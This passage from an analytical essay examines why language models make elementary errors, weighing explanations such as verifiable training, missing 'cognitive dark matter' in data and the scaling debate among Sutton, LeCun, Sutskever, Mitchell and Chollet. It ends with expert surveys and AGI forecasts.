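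More computation per answer can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. Its written reasoning sometimes included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

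This is an elementary error, and here extra computation made it more common. The evidence is good because the researchers controlled how much the model could reason. A more dramatic result for DeepSeek R1, a fall from 70% to 30%, is less convincing because it comes from letting the model reason as long as it liked and comparing its shorter answers with its longer ones. A model that is already confused may write more, so the confusion could have caused the length. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1 showed no such fall.

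The effect also varied between models and tasks. OpenAI's o3 remained fairly stable on the same questions, and it improved with more reasoning when the distraction was computer code. Longer reasoning hardly hurt performance on most of the older inverse-scaling tasks, on which larger networks had done worse than smaller ones. Larger networks and longer chains of thought evidently fail in different ways, so fixing one problem may do little for the other.

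### Answers that software can check

Karpathy attributes the uneven gains to how easily software can score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Software can easily score a mathematical answer or a program, but it cannot reliably tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy thinks more verifiable tasks are easier to automate with this kind of training.

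He also thinks that some of the apparent contradiction comes from people using different products. People who try a free voice assistant see silly mistakes, while those who pay for the best programming agents see them reorganise whole codebases. This surely explains many disagreements about AI, but not why a single model can solve a puzzle and fail a trivial version of it.

The ease of checking answers explains the rapid progress in mathematics and programming well, but it explains elementary errors less well, because many of them are also easy to check. A program can count the letters in a word, compare two decimals or generate a clock face with a known time. A choice between walking and driving is also easy to mark, once someone has written the question. Checkable answers make training possible, but a developer still has to notice the weakness, produce enough varied examples and consider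 the effort worthwhile. The developers of mathematics and programming models met all these conditions and also had customers willing to pay.

### Abilities that leave few traces

Mineault and colleagues put more emphasis on what the training data leaves out. Text and images record what people did, but usually not the thinking that led to it. A finished essay does not show where its writer noticed that the argument was failing and started again. Mineault and colleagues call the abilities missing from the data "cognitive dark matter", which include monitoring one's own work, switching strategy, lifelong learning and common sense.

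They argue that benchmarks neglect the same abilities, so developers often miss the gap. They examined 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Most tested abilities on which AI had already made some progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. Two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which involves new rules, and a customer-service test that requires understanding another person. GPT-5.2 sorted the benchmarks, so the exact categories are somewhat uncertain.

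Their remedy is to train models on records of human thought as well as its results. These records could include eye movements, spoken accounts of solving a problem, brain recordings, and estimates of what people were thinking from psychologists' models. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of data before deciding whether to collect more. They take that figure from earlier neuroscience datasets that proved widely useful, not from evidence about how much data a language model would need.

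The classification they use counts visual perception among the abilities that AI has mastered, but no model in ActiveVision could follow a rope through its crossings. This failure is consistent with the missing-data account, because a photograph of a rope does not record how anyone's eyes moved along it. But nearly any failure could be attributed to some unrecorded thought, so the account needs a test that could show it is wrong.

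### How to test the two explanations

The rope task would make a good test because a program can generate ropes and check the answers, and ordinary images contain almost no record of how people trace a rope. A developer could train three copies of one model. The first would receive only a score for each answer, the second would also learn from recordings of people's eye movements, and the third would get the same amount of extra data as ordinary images, to rule out a general benefit from more data.

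If the copy of the model trained only on scores learned to follow real ropes and roads on a map, verifiability would be the better explanation. If it improved only on the kind of picture it had trained on, as happened when Fu and colleagues trained models on artificial clocks, while the copy trained on eye movements did well on new kinds, that would strongly support the missing-data explanation.

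GPT-4.5 recalled facts better mainly because it was trained on more text. No software checked its answers during most of that training, so verifiability cannot account for every gain. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games shows that an ability on the dark-matter list can improve within months. It seems unlikely that OpenAI needed brain recordings to achieve this, but outsiders don't know enough about Astra's training to say what caused the improvement.

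The explanations also overlap. When reinforcement learning favours a successful chain of thought, it produces a record of the steps that human text leaves out, although the steps are a machine's. Verifiable tasks may therefore be one way to supply the missing data, and this would work best where software can recognise success.

### Which errors have shrunk

The table summarizes the evidence for each type of error. Its "scale" column combines larger models, newer models and longer reasoning, because developers usually change several things at once and seldom publish enough to separate their effects. A dash means the studies described so far do not settle the matter.

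| Error | Shrank with scale? | Shrank with tools? | Shrank with targeted training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting letters | Yes, but small models still made errors in 2026 | Yes, if the model runs code | Probably, for well-known examples |
| Misjudging 9.11 and 9.9 | Yes, rare in standard tests by late 2025 | Yes, if the model runs code | – |
| Wrong digits in long multiplication | Yes, with written steps | Yes | Yes, in very small networks |
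| Missing an unstated condition | Yes in the best models, unevenly in others | – | – |
| Carrying out an impossible request | Not yet | – | – |
| Losing a path in a picture | Not yet, in models up to mid-2026 | Slightly | – |
| Misreading clocks | Partly | – | Only on familiar styles |
| Slips in a long procedure | Partly | Yes, with single steps and voting | – |
| Forgetting corrections between sessions | Not yet | Partly, with notes | Partly, in experiments |

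## The dispute over whether scale is enough

People who disagree about whether scale will produce general intelligence are often answering different questions. One is whether training larger networks on more text is enough. A broader one is whether present designs are enough once developers add reinforcement learning, tools and notes. A person can answer no to the first and yes to the second, and only someone who answers no to both thinks the field needs new ideas.

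Whether scale is enough also depends on the goal. Removing one elementary error is much easier than doing every office job, and a system might do most office jobs without learning as quickly as a person does.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for scale comes from Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, described a pattern in 70 years of AI research:

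1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This helps in the short term.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

In 1997, a program beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and Sutton finds similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision. He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving.

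The lesson is about which methods win in the long run, and it doesn't imply that any particular method is enough for general intelligence. The program that beat Kasparov would not have learned to play checkers even on a computer a million times faster. The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that a fairly simple learning method will acquire the abilities of general intelligence if the network, data and computing power are large enough.

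### The record of predictions

Supporters of scale also point out that models have repeatedly done what critics doubted they could do. In 2024, Patel asked Chollet on his podcast why the best language model shouldn't master the coloured-grid puzzles within a year. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling to*, a forum post about the interview, Chollet called this an empirical question but doubted that approaches based on scaling would work. Scores on the puzzles then rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, and models went on to beat Chollet's later tests too.

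This record is good evidence against the view that language models could never solve such puzzles. But o1 and o3 succeeded through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, after years in which training on more text had helped little. Chollet was therefore largely right about training on text alone, and the record supports the case for scale mainly on the broader question.

Predicting future successes from past ones is extrapolation, and confident extrapolations about AI have often failed. Melanie Mitchell (2026), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives examples in her *Yale Review* essay *Jagged Intelligence*, which has the same title as Karpathy's note. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists.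 Mitchell writes that ten years later AI has replaced no radiologists, and there are too few of them. She thinks such predictions fail partly because a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. Reading a scan is one task, but radiologists also have to relate their tasks to one another and adapt to surprises.

The heads of the leading laboratories are still making bold predictions. Mitchell quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. She also cites Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that AI will replace 40% of human jobs by 2030. Neither prediction depends on text alone being enough, since both companies also use reinforcement learning and tools. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that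 by September, Amodei was calling for developers to slow down the race to build frontier models or risk losing control of them. This suggests he did not expect present methods to stall soon.

### Sutton against language models

Many people have used *The Bitter Lesson* to justify building larger language models, but Sutton does not. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that these models use massive computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects them to run short of human data and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. On this view, language models belong to the first three steps of his pattern rather than the fourth.

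His main argument is that language models are the wrong place to start. In his view, a system can learn what to do only if it has a goal and can find out whether its actions serve that goal, and a language model has no such goal because it learns to produce what a person would say.

The second premise describes training on text well, but not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model gets a higher score for solving a problem. Patel made this objection, using mathematics as his example. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions. In the physical world, he said, it has to learn the consequences of actions by observing them. The distinction is reasonable, though programming agents do act and observe the results on a computer.

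Patel also suggested that a language model could be the starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton granted that this wasn't bad in principle, but said that in practice researchers become attached to the human knowledge and are beaten by those who don't use it. His example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by learning from experience without human knowledge. But AlphaZero could play any number of games against itself with little harm from losing, whereas a system can't learn to manage a company by bankrupting real ones a million times. Human knowledge may be much more useful where mistakes do serious damage.

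Sutton's point about learning after training is harder to answer. He argues that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system in advance about the particular people and problems it will meet. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion of the interview, replies that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model within it does not. This is again the case for notes, which remains unproven over months or years of work.

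Sutton also claims that nothing in present training methods makes a network generalise well. Training finds weights that solve the problems in the data, but when several solutions do so, he argues, nothing in the method favours the one that works on new problems. The two-weight network that lost task A while learning task B illustrates this. Sutton's claim is too strong as a general one, because Morris and colleagues found that models got better at predicting unseen text once they had too much training text to memorise.

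### LeCun and world models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build a company, AMI Labs, around a different approach. According to Alliancy, he told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He had sounded less absolute three months earlier, when he said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). These are very different claims, and evidence of rapid progress counts against each in a different way.

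Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports LeCun's reasoning from a speech in February. He argued that agents need world models because they must predict the consequences of their actions, which language models can't do. A world model predicts how a situation will change, for example what happens to a glass when someone pushes it off a table. LeCun's version, JEPA, makes its predictions within an internal summary of the scene. He thinks generating every detail works for language, which consists of separate symbols, but fails for continuous and noisy data such as video. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and an agent rarely needs to know.

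The first premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second. GPT-6 Astra's results count against it, at least for simple worlds. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. A player who knows that a tile rotates a symbol can predict what stepping on that tile will do. LeCun's premise looks stronger for the physical world. Astra struggled with taps and plugs in the robot tests, and his remark that no robot can do what a cat can do still seems right.

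LeCun's other argument is about the amount of data. He puts all public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child sees in four years, and concludes that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. But if the two amounts are equal, a shortage of text can't be the reason. Even his higher estimate for a child, ten times as much, would hardly settle the question, because so much of that data is repetitive. The argument is stronger if it is about the kind of data, because much of what a child sees, such as how cloth folds, is rarely described in writing. Even then, it applies only to training on text alone, and most frontier models now accept images too.

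In a newer study posted on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. If the claim holds up, better data or a better design can make up for a model's smaller size. A larger model with the same data and design might do better still, so the result wouldn't show that size is useless.

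### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he co-founded OpenAI and helped make the case for scaling. In 2023 he argued that a network has to learn a model of the world to predict text well. By November 2025, when he was running his own company, he was less optimistic. He said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects the current approach to go some distance and then peter out.

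He argues that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. Yet people also learn these subjects reliably from little data, so the human advantage must lie mostly in a better way of learning, which present methods lack.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

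His premise about evolution is weaker than it looks. Mathematics is recent, but people may learn it with much older abilities, such as judging quantities and imagining shapes. He also mentions that brain cells may do more computation than researchers think. That would help the other side, because models might then need more computing power as well as a better method.

The premise that models learn worse than people has become harder to assess since the interview. It still holds for training, where models need vastly more text than a child hears, but not for learning a new game from the context window, where Astra usually needed fewer moves than people. Sutskever could reply that extensive training on other games and puzzles made this possible, and outsiders don't know enough about Astra's training to rule that out.

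Sutskever suggests that people can judge how well they are doing partway through a task, and that models lack this ability. A teenager learning to drive can tell how well it is going without waiting for an examiner. In reinforcement learning, this kind of estimate is called a value function. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas the simplest form of reinforcement learning scores only the final result, even after thousands of steps. But he says developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, so his idea supports a claim about efficiency rather than a fixed limit. He considers generalisation the deeper problem and says he has ideas about it, but he declined to describe them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

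### Bodies, curiosity and explicit rules

Mitchell contrasts how people and language models learn. People have bodies, are curious, intervene in the world to find things out, and care about the results. A language model learns by predicting text, and does so without any of this. She takes its strange errors as a sign that its internal model of the world, if it has one, is not like ours.

That conclusion is well supported, but the model could still be as capable, just as an aeroplane can fly without flying like a bird. Mitchell also quotes a stronger claim from a 2022 essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it is trained. Frontier developers aren't really testing that claim, because their models also learn from images and from trying tasks.

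Recent evidence bears most on the part of her argument about active inquiry. The games in ARC-AGI-3 can't be won without exploring, and in one robot trial Astra moved a second arm to see a vase's opening. A model can therefore seek out information when a task calls for it, even if it has no curiosity of its own. But the illegal chess positions suggest that it often fails to notice something odd that nobody asked about. The importance of having a body is harder to test, because a fair experiment would have to give two systems the same information but let only one gather it by acting.

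Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need the help of explicit symbols and rules. The computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri also argues for explicit knowledge, which people can read and software can apply exactly. On this view, some tasks require a rule to hold in every case, but networks learn approximations that can fail in unusual cases. Long multiplication supports both points, because its rules have no exceptions and networks can get it wrong when they don't write out the steps.

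The conclusion that machines need explicit rules could mean that the rules must be part of the model's own design, or only that a reliable system needs exact rules somewhere. The success of ordinary software tools counts against the first reading. Developers already act as if the second were true whenever they give a model a calculator. Sutton's warning doesn't apply to a calculator as it does to hand-written chess knowledge, because the calculator leaves the model free to learn. But a tool is useless if the model doesn't call it, as happened with the chess library.

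### Positions in between

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants to push scaling as far as possible but thinks general intelligence may also need one or two breakthroughs. He has named consistency as something current systems lack, since they can win medals in mathematics and still make simple mistakes. His position is difficult to refute, because almost any future success will have involved both more scale and some new idea. Consistency is still a useful standard, because a system with impressive average scores can fail to meet it.

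Chollet's position has changed less than one might expect from the scores on his tests. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* describes his view that scaling up models alone no longer brings progress towards intelligence, and that the field is moving towards systems that work out solutions to new problems much as programmers do. In the abstract of a late-2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) writes that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of training on text, "has plateaued on true generalization". He favours combining neural networks with program synthesis, in which a machine searches for a short program that solves the problem.

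Astra's logical rules and private shorthand look much like that second ingredient. If so, both sides were partly right: Chollet correctly identified what was missing, but a language model acquired it through further training, without a separate program-search system. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, still does not treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, and the result does not refute his claim about training on text alone.

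### Whether repairs go beyond the famous example

Supporters of scale can answer nearly every embarrassing error by pointing to a newer model that gets the question right. This is convincing only if the new model can also solve other problems of the same kind, and hasn't just learned the answer to that question.

Chollet has argued that much of the apparent progress comes from people patching one weakness at a time. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* describes his view that these fixes are superficial, brittle and too laborious to scale. Sutskever suspects a less deliberate process, in which company teams creating new reinforcement learning tasks take ideas from the benchmarks on which they want the next model to do well.

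Mitchell reports a sign of the problem in GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The sharp drop at that date suggests that the model had seen many of the earlier problems, although the later ones might have been harder. She also describes a network from 2018 that accurately identified malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of them often included a ruler. A repaired model could similarly give the right answer because of an irrelevant cue.

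The same test works for famous errors, if researchers write new variations after a model's release. Suppose an old model always gets the famous question wrong and gets 40% of new variations right, while its successor always gets the famous question right and gets 55% of the variations right. Anyone who tries only the famous question will see a 100-point improvement, but the ability has improved by 15 points.

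By this standard, some errors have been repaired more fully than others. The decimal error seems largely repaired, since nearly all the models tested in late 2025 could sort whole lists of numbers. The letter-counting repair was narrower, because models still made errors on altered versions of "strawberry".

The car-wash repair falls between these two. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a condition of this kind, so their improvement went well beyond the original question. But both still sometimes acted on conditions that no longer applied, so some of the improvement may have come from a general tendency to assume that such conditions apply. The paired questions that revealed this are the kind of control experiment that Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals.

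Narrow repairs can still be worth a lot. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of error, and the *k*th most common occurs 1/*k* times as often as the most common. Fixing the top 100 kinds would remove

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000) = 5.19 / 9.79

or 53% of all errors. Fixing the next 100 would remove only another 7%. A developer who patches errors one at a time would therefore make rapid progress at first and then slow down, with a large number of rare errors left over. Sutton's point about the size of the world applies to these, since nobody can list them in advance.

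### Whether a new failure shows a limit

Failure on a new test is weak evidence of a lasting limit, though sceptics often cite it, as the history of Chollet's tests shows. Models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but they mastered ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months and went from almost nothing to well over half marks on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months.

Researchers also build tests from tasks that models fail, discarding the ones they pass. Models are therefore likely to score low at first, and a low score is weak evidence of what they can't learn. Once a test is public, developers can work to raise their models' scores, which often rise faster than the underlying ability.

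However, a test that models eventually pass can still have revealed a real limit. Models succeeded on ARC-AGI-1 because of a new kind of training rather than more text, as one would expect if text alone was not enough. So the reason a failure ended matters as well as how long it lasted. Sutskever points out that this reason can be ambiguous, because when developers find a better way to train a model and then apply more computing power to it, some people will call the result scaling and others research.

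ActiveVision is too new to judge in this way. In July 2026, people could follow a rope that no frontier model could, so researchers could still find simple tasks far beyond the models, but this doesn't show that developers had tried to fix the weakness and failed. If several developers trained models specifically to follow ropes and roads over the next few years, and the models still failed on new kinds of picture, the case for a lasting limit would be much stronger.

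Fixed weights are a different kind of limit because they are part of the design. No amount of training before release can put into the weights what a user will say next month. The dispute here is whether notes can make up for this limit, and a low score on another benchmark would not settle it.

### What surveys and forecasts measure

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI experts. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The wording leaves unclear which approaches count as current. An expert who took it to mean only training on text could have answered "unlikely" and not been surprised by the reasoning models that followed. The question also did not ask when AGI would arrive, so an expert could doubt present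 methods and still expect new ones soon.

Forecasts ask about dates, but their targets differ so much that the dates are hard to compare.

| | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI that can do the programming of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply | 2027 |
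| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that can learn as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| LeCun, September 2026 | Intelligence superior to ours | Probably at some point, but not within three years |

The panel's target is very demanding. Most people could not match a 90th-percentile professional in even one occupation, let alone all of them, so a machine could have general intelligence in the ordinary sense long before it met this standard. The panel's median chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Together, the two medians imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. Medians from a group don't combine exactly, but this means the panel does not think AGI is more likely than not by 2050.

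The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates since *AI 2027*, though they remain far earlier than 2050. It forecasts superhuman programmers, a much narrower target than the panel's. Software can check the results of programming, and models have improved fastest at this kind of work. Someone could consistently expect superhuman programmers before 2030 and the panel's version of AGI around 2050. The two forecasts conflict only if superhuman programmers would quickly produce the other abilities AGI needs, as the group's scenario assumes. That depends on whether those abilities mainly require better software or also slow and expensive experience of the world, as Sutton and LeCun believe.
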